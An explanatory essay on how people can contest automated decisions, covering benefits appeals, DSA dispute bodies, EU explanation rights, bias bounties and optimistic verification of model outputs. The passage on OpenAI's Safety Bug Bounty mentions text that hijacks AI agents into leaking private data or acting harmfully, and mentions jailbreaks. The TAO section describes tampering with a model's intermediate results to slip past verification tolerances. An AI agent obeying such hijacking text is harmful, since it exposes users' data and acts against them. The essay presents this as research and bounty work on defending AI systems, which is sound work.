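People appealed more often when the care was more expensive, but they won less often. The model predicts this pattern if people appeal weaker cases when more is at stake, but three kinds of care are too few to prove it, and their patients differ in other ways. Even when an appeal succeeded, the first denial delayed care by five to six days on average.

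KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the newest figures. In 2025, the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. The rules required insurers to publish percentages but not the number of appeals, so the figures don't show whether the share of denials that people appeal has changed. The drop in the reversal rate from 80.7% to 67% doesn't show that insurers have become stricter, because the 2025 figures cover fewer insurers and exclude urgent requests.

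Insurers reversed denials less often in two other public programmes, 47% of the time in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the Affordable Care Act marketplace. The inspector general suggested that automatic outside review might explain the difference. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, so the insurer has a motive to review the denial more carefully. The other two programmes have no such rule. A benefits agency could adopt automatic review with little extra work for applicants, who would not have to file a second appeal.

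### Complaints and disputes under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users complain to an online platform free of charge when it removes their content, suspends their account or leaves up something they reported. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested in this way. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and found that the platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. The rate ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN.

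Users who are still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator, but very few do. In the same six months, the platforms rejected about 27.6 million complaints, while users brought 14,989 disputes, or roughly one for every 1,800 rejections. The dispute bodies charge users nothing, so fees can't be the reason so few users go to them.

Many users don't know that out-of-court dispute settlement bodies exist. Hughes (2026), in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, writes that most people in the EU had never heard of the bodies when they began work in 2024. Hughes runs one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, which received its highest daily number of disputes from individuals when it published its second report. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* also lists the way platforms tell users about this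 option as one of five problem areas.

Maynard found that 85.5% of the disputes the bodies decided went against the platforms, but a platform can lose without anyone finding an error. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) records 10,285 decisions in the year to March 2026. In 7,378 of them, the Centre ruled for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content. It reviewed the content in the other 2,907 and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of them. If defaults were counted as errors, the error rate across all the decisions would be 88%.

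Winning doesn't always help the user either, because these rulings aren't binding. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report figures from User Rights, a Berlin dispute body where Eder and Russo work. Cases ended in line with User Rights' view almost 90% of the time at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. If the benefits agency carried out only 13% of the rulings against it, Rc would fall from $2,100 to $273, and a wrongly refused applicant would gain $63 on average by appealing with the $200 fee.

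### How competition removed the European fee

The law's first draft contained a fee much like Shavell's. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, trace the fee to a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec in 2018 and 2019. Participants played a game that imitated content moderation, in which users paid a noticeable fee to bring a dispute. The platform reimbursed the user and paid the dispute body only if the user won. With this fee and binding rulings, the platforms' decisions became more accurate.

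The final law made rulings non-binding and reduced the fee to an optional, nominal one. Users can choose among the bodies, so a body that charges loses cases to those that don't. Appeals Centre Europe announced a fee of €5 but never collected it, Italy's body dropped a planned €10, and Hungary's regulator abolished a fee of about €10 in March 2026. All eleven bodies are now free for users, and platforms pay even when they win.

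Sullivan and colleagues argue that this arrangement rewards quantity over quality. They run or advise a working group of platforms, and platforms would save money if there were fewer disputes. The figures only partly support their argument. About half of the cases that Appeals Centre Europe and User Rights received fell outside their scope or lacked information. A fee might have kept some of those out, but so might a clearer form. Users won most of the cases that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed, which suggests that most of those claims had merit. An agency that wants to charge applicants a fee should charge the same fee whichever judge they choose.

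### Why the reversal rate isn't the error rate

People choose whether to appeal, so the decisions they contest aren't a random sample, and a reversal rate of 60% or 80% doesn't mean that most decisions are wrong. The benefits agency's judge reverses 70% of appeals if only wrongly refused applicants appeal and 16% if everyone refused does, although one refusal in ten is wrong in both cases. Suppose half of another agency's refusals are wrong and everyone it refuses appeals. With the same judge, its reversal rate would be 40%, so it would look better than the first agency at 70%.

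The Medicare Advantage figures show that appeals provide little information about the people who don't appeal. Insurers reversed about 9% of all denials on appeal in 2024 and upheld about 2%. Nobody appealed the other 88.5%. Insurers might have reversed none or all of those on appeal, so the share of all denials that would be reversed if everyone appealed could be anywhere from 9% to 98%. To narrow the range, somebody has to recheck a random sample of the unappealed denials.

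Some reversals don't correct errors. As KFF points out, a doctor may have left a document out of the first request and added it on appeal. An insurer may also reverse its decision to avoid independent review, because losing there would lower its plan's quality rating. An operator that publishes reversal rates should therefore also publish the number of decisions, the number of appeals and the reason for each reversal, with defaults counted separately.

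### Rights to contest a decision and to have it explained

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents or a law allows it. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A benefits agency would usually rely on a law, which must contain its own suitable safeguards.

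In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score is itself a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. So a public agency probably can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an official sign whatever the model recommends. The national data protection regulators also read the word "decision" broadly. Their joint *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (EDPB, 2026) leave open whether choosing what a user sees on a platform can count as a decision when the consequences are serious.

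In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a telephone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. The judgment gives people affected by such decisions a right to the real reason, though they still can't tell from one letter whether they have received it.

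Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right for people to get an explanation when an organisation relies on certain high-risk AI systems for a decision that seriously affects them. These systems include those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits. The organisation has to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, even if an official made the final choice. Article 86 doesn't include a right to have the decision overturned.

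Article 86 of the AI Act applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But an amendment in July 2026 postponed the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, so it is uncertain how much explanation an applicant can demand before then. An agency designing a scheme now could explain its refusals anyway, since its appeals depend on applicants knowing the reasons.

A right to contest is also of little use if the same software decides the appeal. Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act forbids platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means. In January 2026, the parliamentary question *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (European Parliament, 2026) asked the Commission how it enforces this rule.

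### Appealing as a group

When few of the people affected appeal, an organisation can appeal for them. In a representative appeal, a charity or union acts for people who have authorised it. In a collective appeal, one ruling covers everyone in the same position, which may include people who do not know they have a case. Both spread the cost of preparing a case over many people.

In this example, the agency refused 4,000 applicants with irregular pay, 800 of them wrongly. If a tenth of those 800 appeal separately, the judge reverses 56 refusals and restores $168,000. If an advice charity instead proves that the system misreads back pay, the judge can order the agency to ask all 4,000 applicants for their payslips and decide again. If that finds every error, it would restore $2.4 million, or $600 for each file reviewed, twice as much per file as a random check. The judge should order a recheck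 instead of reversing all 4,000 refusals, because 3,200 of them were correct.

Organisations already bring some disputes under the Digital Services Act. Appeals Centre Europe attributes its busiest month, March 2026, to strong engagement from user groups. Organisations also learn which dispute body can help. HateAid (2025), a German group that supports people who face abuse online, sent Appeals Centre Europe only two cases when it tested the system, because that body examined whether content broke platform rules and not whether it was illegal, a distinction few individual users would have known about.

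European law allows this kind of help, with limits. The Digital Services Act lets users authorise a non-profit organisation to exercise their rights. The GDPR lets people authorise one to complain to a regulator or go to court for them, and each country decides whether such organisations may act without authorisation.

Requiring authorisation leaves much of the take-up problem in place, because the charity must first find the people who were refused. A collective appeal that includes everyone unless they opt out avoids this, but it gives the representative power over people it has never met. The representative might accept a low settlement to save its own costs, or lose a weak test case and leave the whole group worse off. Class actions reduce part of this risk by requiring a court to approve any settlement, as in the case over Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used averaged income figures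 to claim back benefits. An agency's scheme could give its judge the same power and let anyone who opts out bring their own appeal.

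## Bounties for finding patterns of error

The cleaner's payslips proved that the benefits agency was wrong about her, but no single file could prove that it was wrong about one in five of the refused applicants with irregular pay. *Everyday algorithm auditing* draws the same distinction. When Google's photo app labelled Black people "gorillas", one picture was enough to justify a correction. But when the researcher Latanya Sweeney searched for her own name and saw an advertisement linking it to an arrest record, she had to search for many other names and compare the results before she could say whether the system discriminated.

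Suppose a researcher rechecks 200 randomly chosen refusals of people with irregular pay and 200 refusals of other people. She should find about 40 errors in the first sample and 15 in the second, a difference of 12.5 percentage points, give or take about seven points. With only 20 files from each group, she would expect four errors in the first and one or two in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At half an hour per file, the larger comparison takes 200 hours, so a bounty has to be large enough to justify that much work.

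### Designing the bounty

The agency first has to define which errors it will pay people to find. According to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, the definition has to be clear without excluding biases that nobody expected. The agency could offer to pay challengers for finding any group, defined by information on the application form, whose refusals are clearly more likely to be wrong than other people's. A challenger could then name a group the agency had never considered, but couldn't claim money for arguing that the law is unfair.

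The severity scale affects which errors people look for. If the agency scores a pattern by the money wrongly withheld, the 800 errors about irregular pay count for $2.4 million. Suppose it also refuses 50 people because its software cuts off long surnames, and 40 of those refusals are wrong. That pattern counts for only $120,000, although the agency is wrong about 80% of the group. Few people would search for it if rewards depended on the total loss. The agency could score each pattern both by total loss and by the error rate within the group, and use the higher score.

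Rewards can be fixed prizes or a payment for each confirmed finding. Fixed prizes limit the operator's spending, but most entrants earn nothing. Paying for each finding is fairer to entrants, but the operator needs some way to cap the total. Very large rewards can also attract careless reports.

Security bounties generally don't pay for a flaw that somebody has already reported. That rule is harder to apply to groups, because groups overlap. Suppose a second challenger shows that the agency wrongly refused 300 seasonal workers, 240 of whom also belong to the irregular-pay group. The agency could treat the second report as a duplicate, pay for all 300 errors, or pay only for the 60 new ones, which would reward what the second challenger added.

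The rules also have to specify when a challenger may publish. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms* observes that companies running security bounties typically have a right to keep the findings secret. The platforms that manage these bounties tend to favour the companies in their decisions because they depend on them for income. A fixed publication date, say 90 days after the report, would give the agency time to respond without letting it keep the finding secret.

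Finally, somebody has to fix the problem. The League says an organisation needs something like a digestive system to prioritise, assess and act on reports. For the irregular-pay pattern, the agency would have to change how it treats back pay and recheck the 4,000 people it has already refused.

### Twitter's image-cropping contest

Twitter used a model to predict which point in a photograph people would look at first, and cropped the preview around that point. In 2020, users noticed that the model seemed to favour white faces over Black ones, and tested this together by posting pictures. Twitter's own study confirmed that the model did not treat everyone fairly. In May 2021 the company began showing standard photographs uncropped, as it recounts in *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*.

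Twitter then held a contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Its team had about four weeks to plan it, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image cropping* (2021). Twitter published the model and the cropping code, and asked for harms beyond those it had already identified. Entrants had one week from 30 July to describe a harm, explain why it mattered, provide code that reproduced it and suggest a score for their entry.

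Four judges scored the entries. Harms from ordinary photographs earned more points than harms that required a doctored image. Within each category, denigration, stereotyping and underrepresentation earned more than damage to reputation, mental health or income. The judges then adjusted the points for severity, the number of users affected, the quality of the evidence and creativity. They also considered how likely an unintentional harm was, or how easily someone could cause an intentional one.

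Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student, won the first prize of $3,500. He showed that beauty filters could raise a face's score and that the model gave higher scores to young, slim faces with light or warm skin, according to Lifewire's *Twitter shares results of algorithmic bias bounty challenge*. Second prize and two special prizes were $1,000 each, and third prize was $500. About 25 of the roughly 30 entrants received nothing, and the $7,000 prize fund averaged about $230 per entrant for up to a week's work.

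The survey summarises the League's criticisms of the contest. Awarding points for the number of users affected discouraged people from looking for harms to small groups, such as trans people. The users who first raised the problem received no reward or recognition. Twitter also kept the winning entries' scores secret, so other organisations couldn't learn how the scale worked in practice.

In *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, Kayser-Bril objected that the cropping model was relatively unimportant, while the systems that choose what content and advertisements users see remained closed. This limits what can be concluded from the contest. Twitter risked little by inviting criticism of a model whose faults were already public and which it had begun to withdraw. The contest did show that outsiders could find further biases within a week in a model the company had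 already studied.

### The other contests

The survey found five bias-bounty programmes, all time-limited contests run by organisations in the United States. Its search ended in November 2024.

| Organiser | What entrants did | Time allowed | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | Looked for harms in its image-cropping model | 1 week | $7,000 |
| Bias Buccaneers, 2022 | Built a model to label artificial faces by skin tone, gender and age | 6 weeks | $16,000 |
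| US Department of Defense, 2024 | Looked for bias in a language model's answers | 6 weeks | $24,000 |
| Bugcrowd, a security platform, 2024 | Looked for bias in clients' language models | Client decides | Depends on severity |
| Humane Intelligence, 2024 | Three contests: harmful chatbot answers, extremist images and tree-planting sites | 6 weeks to 2 months each | About $10,000 each |

Several of these contests paid people to build something rather than to find errors in a system already in use. Twitter was the only company that had run a contest on its own AI tool. Apart from Bugcrowd's private work, none of the programmes tested a system that decides who gets a benefit, a loan or a job.

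The market research firm Forrester predicted that many large companies would offer bias bounties or something similar in 2022, but few did. Kayser-Bril's explanation for the small rewards may also explain this. A security flaw can cost a company money and bring penalties from regulators, whereas the people harmed by a biased algorithm are often not its paying customers, and regulators rarely intervene. The explanation applies even more strongly to a benefits agency, which saves money when it wrongly refuses someone.

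### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for misuse and safety problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws. Much of it concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Researchers can report text that hijacks an agent and makes it leak private information or do something harmful. They can also report leaks of the company's confidential information, ways around its account restrictions, and agents that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale.

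A hijacking attack has to work at least 50% of the time. This makes sense because an AI agent may respond differently to the same text, so one success could be a fluke. But an attack that works one time in five would fail the test, even if an attacker could repeat it with little effort. The benefits agency needs a different threshold because, if its model gives the same answer whenever it reads the same file, repeating the cleaner's case shows nothing about other applicants. A challenger should have to show a difference in error rates across enough files.

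OpenAI's top reward is $7,500 for a severe, consistently reproducible problem reported with clear steps for reducing it, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI decides whether to pay and how much. It excludes general "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to break its content rules, although it sometimes runs private bounties for specific dangers, such as biological risks.

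The listed categories do not include unfair treatment of a group. A researcher who found it would have to rely on a clause that lets OpenAI consider other flaws case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and have a distinct, practical fix. A pattern spread across thousands of decisions may have no such fix. The programme is therefore a poor model for the benefits agency, despite its broad name.

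### What the operators published and fixed

Few of the bias bounties have left a public record of what happened to their findings. Twitter made its main correction before its contest, so the correction wasn't a result of the bounty. In the Department of Defense contest, the winner, security professional Keith Hoodlet, found that the language model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men. The survey doesn't mention any change to the model as a result. The Department had announced a second contest, but the survey found no information about it.

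The survey found no results or winners for the Bias Buccaneers contest, and the organisation's website was no longer accessible. Its evidence shows that bounties can find biases, but it does not report what share of submissions was confirmed in any of the five programmes, what each confirmed finding cost, or how often a finding led to a repair. The operator of a new scheme could publish these figures without revealing personal data.

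### Paying for a better model

A different kind of bounty would test each claim automatically and repair the error at the same time. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022) asked challengers to submit two programs, *g*, which decides whether a case belongs to a group, and *h*, which makes the decisions for that group. The operator runs both on a holdout set, a collection of cases with known answers that challengers can't see.

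Let *μ* be the group's share of all cases, and let Δ be the current system's error rate in that group minus the error rate of *h* there. If the operator uses *h* for the group and keeps its current system for everyone else, the overall error rate falls by *μ* × Δ.

Suppose the benefits agency opens a bounty on its 20,000 refusals, 10% of which are wrong. A new application form collects six months of pay, but the agency's model still uses only the latest month. A challenger writes one program that picks out people whose pay varies and another that averages their pay over six months. The group picked out contains 4,000 refusals, so *μ*, its share of all refusals, is 0.2. The second program reduces the error rate in this group from 20% to 12%. The overall error rate falls by 0.2 × 8, or 1.6 percentage points, from 10% to 8.4%, and 320 more people get the right answer.

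Challengers have to submit a better model because a high error rate doesn't prove that anyone could do better. For example, a face recognition system will make many mistakes on blurred photographs, but these may be unavoidable because the photographs lack detail. Challengers also have to define the group by a rule. If they could submit a list of bad decisions, they could pick a few mistakes that have no bearing on new cases.

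Each time the operator accepts a submission, it adds a rule in front of its current system. The rule uses *h* for cases in *g* and leaves all other cases to the existing system. Because groups may overlap, a later rule could undo an earlier improvement. For example, a rule for people over 60 might work less well for older people with irregular pay than the irregular-pay rule did. The method therefore checks every previously accepted group. If an earlier version of the system was sufficiently better for one of them, the method sends that group's cases back to that version.

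This protection is approximate, and the order of submissions still matters. In an experiment on employment data from New York State, Globus-Harris and colleagues submitted the same demographic groups in two orders. The final overall error rates differed by only 0.04 percentage points, but the rates for Black people differed by 6.5 points. An agency using this method should therefore publish the results for each group after every update.

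### Why the payouts have a limit

Each accepted submission has to lower the overall error rate by a minimum amount, *ε*. If the error rate starts at *ℓ*₀, then after *T* accepted submissions it can be no higher than *ℓ*₀ − *Tε*. An error rate can't fall below zero, so

*T* ≤ *ℓ*₀ / *ε*

If the initial error rate is 10% and each accepted submission must reduce it by at least 0.5 percentage points, the operator can accept at most 0.10 / 0.005 = 20 submissions. If it pays $5,000 for each, it will pay at most $100,000 in total. It could instead pay $10,000 for each percentage point of improvement, which has the same maximum and gives larger rewards for larger improvements.

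The real total will usually be lower. If 4% of refusals would still be wrong under the best possible model, only six points of improvement remain and the operator can accept at most 12 submissions. The limit also assumes that the cases stay the same. If next year's applicants are different, the error rate may rise and there will be new improvements to pay for.

If a submission must lower the overall error rate by at least 0.5 percentage points to qualify, none can qualify by correcting errors in a group with fewer than 100 of the 20,000 refusals, even if every refusal in the group is wrong. For example, correcting all 40 wrong refusals caused by long surnames would lower the rate by only 0.2 points. The agency would need a separate reward for such cases, with its own budget and a person to judge them.

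### Using the same test cases many times

The operator has to estimate the true improvement from the holdout set. A challenger who sees an exact score after every attempt can make random changes and keep the ones that score well. Eventually her model will fit the peculiarities of the holdout cases without being any better for new applicants.

Globus-Harris and colleagues limit this by telling challengers only whether each submission was accepted. Few submissions can be accepted, so a long series of attempts brings almost only rejections and reveals little about the test cases. This leaves so few possible series of answers that the researchers can prove the test will probably be reliable for all of them, whatever strategy the challengers use.

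The estimates still have some error, so the guarantee is looser than the simple limit suggests. The operator accepts a submission if its measured gain is at least three quarters of *ε*. With enough test cases, every accepted submission then has a true gain of at least half of *ε*, and every rejected one has a true gain below *ε*. The limit stays at 20 only if every accepted submission has a true gain of at least 0.5 points, so the operator has to set *ε* at one point. It may then reject some improvements between 0.5 and one point.

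For up to *U* submissions and a probability *δ* that the guarantee fails, the number of test cases has to be at least

*n* = 65 ln(2*U*/*δ*) / *ε*³

If *δ* is 5%, increasing submissions from 1,000 to a million requires only about 65% more test cases. But with *ε* at one point, even 1,000 submissions require about 690 million cases. The paper mentions that adding random noise to the test would reduce the requirement, in this case to roughly 70 million, but the agency refuses only 20,000 people a year.

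The formula covers the worst case. A smaller set may work well in practice, but with one the agency couldn't claim the mathematical guarantee. It could limit the number of attempts per challenger and confirm each accepted improvement on a second, untouched set of cases before paying.

### Two experiments with students

The 2022 paper informally describes a trial with 83 students in 36 teams at the University of Pennsylvania. Each team used American census data and worked on its own copy of the system instead of improving a shared model. The software showed teams their error rates on the holdout set after every attempt, without the safeguard described above. The trial therefore tested whether students could find improvements, but not whether the full method works.

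Teams that combined their own judgement with automated searches did better than teams that relied on algorithms alone. One of the most successful teams had 15 changes accepted, which reduced the error rate from 27.96% to 16.68%. Almost all of the improvement came from its first two changes, one for men and one for women. Together these covered everyone, so the team had simply replaced the weak starting model. None of the other 13 changes lowered the overall error rate by more than 0.04 percentage points, so a minimum gain of 0.5 points would have ruled them all out.

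*Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) reports on a different class, held in 2023 with 139 students in 45 teams. This time the teams worked on a shared model, which predicted the incomes of people in southern US states. They made 6,914 submissions in slightly over a month, and 20 changes from 11 teams were accepted.

The shared model's final error was only about 0.01% lower than that of the best single team's model. The starting model was already fairly accurate, so the students had less room for improvement than the 2022 class. Across all the models, the acceptance rate was 25.8% for groups that students chose by hand and 13.6% for groups found automatically. These figures leave out one team that automated its search and sent in 3,137 submissions, which created a long queue for everyone else. Globus-Harris and colleagues recommend a daily limit on submissions.

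They also suggest raising rewards as a contest goes on, because one team made the first seven accepted changes and later improvements were harder to find. The agency could do this and still limit its total spending if it fixed the highest rate per percentage point in advance. It would also need to run challengers' programs in isolation, because they might contain malicious code and would have access to applicants' data.

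### When the recorded answers are wrong

An automatic test is reliable only if the answers in its holdout set are correct. If the agency used its own past decisions as the answers, the test would count the refusal of the cleaner's claim as correct and a program's decision to grant her benefit as an error. Programs that handled back pay better would score worse. The agency therefore has to recheck the test cases first, and ask applicants for evidence that isn't in their files.

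Missing information causes a similar problem. Under the old form, which recorded one month of pay, no program could have recognised the cleaner's back pay. Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't correct errors caused by unrepresentative data or by facts nobody collected, but they say it can still show where to collect more. If many skilled challengers fail to reduce a group's high error rate, the operator has reason to look for missing information about that group.

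### Who takes part and who judges

Four of the five programmes in the survey were open to the public, but most winners had technical backgrounds. The League warns against excluding community advocates and people from outside computer science. The Department of Defense required no coding, and Humane Intelligence offered separate levels, including one for a written argument. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest software that would turn a collection of bad decisions into a rule identifying the group they belong to, then try to train a better model. An advice worker could use it to submit a folder of suspicious refusal letters. The approach is promising, but the two student trials did not test it on people without technical training.

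*Everyday algorithm auditing* warns that money could also weaken the motives of people who already report errors without pay, though it did not measure this effect. Users tested Twitter's cropping by sharing examples and building on one another's ideas, but a bounty that pays only for the first complete report gives people a reason to keep their clues secret. The study proposes letting ordinary users look for problems first and having experts investigate what they find. The agency could also pay whoever supplied the first useful clue, which would address the League's complaint that Twitter's users went unrewarded.

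A company that runs its own bounty judges complaints against itself. According to the survey, a researcher named Lopez argued in an article that Twitter's contest strengthened the company's position in the debate about bias while many entrants worked without pay. An operator that uses an automatic test has less room to reject an awkward claim than OpenAI, which uses its own discretion. But the operator still chooses the test cases, decides which mistakes count and sets the minimum gain, so an independent judge is needed for those choices too. If the agency set the minimum at two points instead of 0.5, it could follow its own rules and still reject the irregular-pay submission, leaving 320 people with the wrong answer.

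## Disputes over single outputs, backed by deposits

An operator has little room to twist a ruling when the only question is whether a published program, run on one particular file, gives the answer the operator announced. *Optimistic verification* is a procedure for settling that question with money at stake. The name comes from treating every output as correct unless somebody disputes it. At the benefits agency it would work like this:

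1. The agency publishes the fingerprint of its model and pays a deposit to an outside body, such as an ombudsman's office.
2. For each application, it posts its decision with fingerprints of the data it used and of the intermediate results of the calculation.
3. If nobody disputes the decision within the challenge window, the agency gets the deposit back.
4. A challenger who has run the same model on the same data and got a different answer puts up her own deposit and disputes the decision.
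5. She and the agency compare their intermediate results until they find the earliest step on which they differ.
6. The judge re-runs that one step. Whoever got it wrong forfeits the deposit, and part of it can go to the winner.

### Finding the first wrong step

Suppose again that a regional office still runs version 3 of the agency's system instead of the announced version 4. Version 4 deducts $150 a month from an applicant's income for each child, while version 3 deducts $100. The office refuses a father of two. An advice charity that has a copy of version 4 runs it on his data and disputes the refusal.

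| Step | Agency's result | Charity's result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read monthly pay | $2,300 | $2,300 |
| 2. Subtract $300 tax | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 3. Subtract $80 pension contributions | $1,920 | $1,920 |
| 4. Subtract $70 travel costs | $1,850 | $1,850 |
| 5. Subtract the allowance for two children | $1,650 | $1,550 |
| 6. Add $20 interest on savings | $1,670 | $1,570 |
| 7. Add $30 of other income | $1,700 | $1,600 |
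| 8. Compare with the $1,650 limit | Refuse | Grant |

The two sides first compare their results at the midpoint, after step 4. Both have $1,850, so the disagreement must lie in steps 5 to 8. Their results differ after step 6, which leaves steps 5 and 6. They also differ after step 5, so three rounds have narrowed the dispute to that step. The judge subtracts two allowances of $150 from the agreed $1,850 and gets $1,550, so the agency loses its deposit.

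Computer scientists call this repeated halving *bisection*. It always finds a step to test, because two calculations that start from the same data and end with different answers must differ at some step. Bisecting a calculation with *n* steps takes log₂ *n* rounds, rounded up, which is 10 rounds for a thousand steps, 20 for a million and 30 for a billion.

The agency must commit to all its intermediate figures at the start, because it could avoid being caught if it were free to invent new ones during the search. *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) works through a four-step calculation. The operator hashes the first two results together and the last two together, then hashes those two hashes into a single fingerprint and posts it. If the challenger's fingerprint differs, both sides reveal their two intermediate hashes. In the example, the first hashes match and the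 second don't, so both sides reveal results 3 and 4. They differ on result 3, so the judge runs only the third step, starting from the second result, which both sides accept.

Bisection is unnecessary when the judge can re-run the whole computation. *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (2025) gives the example of checking whether a request belongs to a batch of 4,096. Bisection takes 21 moves from each player, but a judge with enough computing power can do the whole check in one step. The agency's judge could likewise run all eight steps in the table at once. Bisection becomes useful when the model is too large for the judge to run.

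### From rival servers to blockchains

The method began without deposits. In *Refereed delegation of computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) considered a user with a weak computer who gives a long calculation to several servers she doesn't trust. If their answers differ, she acts as referee and narrows the disagreement until she knows which server is wrong. She gets the right answer as long as one server is honest. The researchers tested a prototype on live cloud servers, and *Refereed Learning* (2025) reports that one of their protocols is now in commercial use among competing providers.

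Having several servers do every calculation multiplies the work. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) describes a game in which one party proposes an answer and another can challenge it, so others repeat the calculation only to check it. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, built a payment system called Truebit around such a game. A "Solver" puts up a deposit and posts an answer, and anyone can become a "Challenger". The Ethereum blockchain acts as the judge. It can reliably do only very small calculations, but the game requires it to run only one small step.

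Canetti and colleagues assumed that at least one server is honest. Teutsch and Reitwießner thought it unrealistic to expect anyone to check a large public system without pay, so Truebit rewards checkers and occasionally forces a Solver to submit a wrong answer for them to find. Truebit still assumes that the judge always rules correctly and that nobody can block a challenger's messages.

Optimistic rollups carry out transactions outside Ethereum and post the results to Ethereum, where others can dispute them. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), a dishonest party could win a dispute by keeping the honest party's moves off the blockchain, so the major rollups allow about seven days for challenges. If a benefits agency received the challenger's replies itself, it could cheat in a similar way by deliberately losing one. The outside body that holds the deposits should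 therefore also receive and date every reply.

An opponent with enough money can also wear down an honest party by making many false claims at once. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) explains that, when several parties claim different results, the method of Canetti and colleagues eliminates at least one of them in each search. The honest party's work can therefore grow in proportion to the number of claims. If one search takes 20 rounds, 100 false claims could take 2,000 rounds. Each claim needs its own deposit for this attack to be expensive.

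A rollup can work with a single operator. *Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* (2022) describes Arbitrum, which at the time had one central operator whose results anyone could check and challenge. A benefits agency would likewise be a single operator whose decisions anyone could check and challenge.

### Why honest machines disagree

These procedures compare fingerprints, which show whether two results differ but not by how much. The procedures therefore work only if different computers running the same calculation correctly get exactly the same result, which often doesn't happen with neural networks.

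Running the same neural network twice can give slightly different numbers, even on the same chip, because of rounding. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and gets 1,000 again when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. GPUs, the chips that run most large neural networks, split long sums into parts and add them in an order that depends on the chip and its software, so the rounding can differ between runs.

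*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) solves this by accepting small differences. Before anyone uses a model, its owner runs it on several types of GPU and measures how far the results differ after each operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, when the model is run honestly. Yao and colleagues used 50 inputs per model and four types of GPU, and set the tolerances at three times the largest differences. The owner publishes these tolerances with the model's fingerprint so that nobody can change them during a dispute.

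A challenger can open a dispute if her result differs from the operator's by more than the tolerance. The operator divides the calculation into parts, and the challenger picks the first part in which the difference is too large. They repeat this with the chosen part until a single operation is left. If the operator's result for that operation falls outside a limit derived from the rules of computer arithmetic, the operator loses. Otherwise, a committee re-runs the operation and votes on whether the result is within the measured tolerance. For language models, that tolerance is 100 to 1,000 times stricter than the arithmetic limit.

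Tests of TAO covered four models, including Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, and BERT-large, an older one. The models consist of roughly 1,000 to 5,000 operations, so a dispute took 11 to 13 rounds when the operator split the calculation in two each time. For BERT-large, splitting it into 12 parts reduced this to about three rounds. The challenger's computing work during a dispute was between 0.39 and 1.24 times that of an ordinary run. When there was no dispute, the required settings slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3%.

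A dishonest operator might be able to exploit the tolerances, so Yao and colleagues attacked three of the models by changing intermediate results just enough to alter the final answer. No attack succeeded against the measured tolerances, even after the researchers tripled them. Up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded against the arithmetic limit alone, and up to 58.6% of attacks on BERT-large succeeded against a version of that limit that allows for the worst possible rounding. The committee is therefore essential, and the method works only if most of its members are honest.

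In a test on 1,000 honest inputs, none set off a dispute. The true rate could still be about 0.3%, which would mean 300 disputes if somebody checked all 100,000 of the agency's decisions. New chips or software can also produce differences that the owner never measured, and honest operators could then face disputes until the owner updates the tolerances.

For yes-or-no decisions, even a tiny difference in scores can change the outcome. If the agency refuses everyone who scores below 0.5, two machines that are both working correctly might compute 0.4999999 and 0.5000001 and so reach opposite decisions. Yao and colleagues suggest fixing a tie-breaking rule in advance. For example, the agency could grant any application whose score is within the tolerance of the cut-off.

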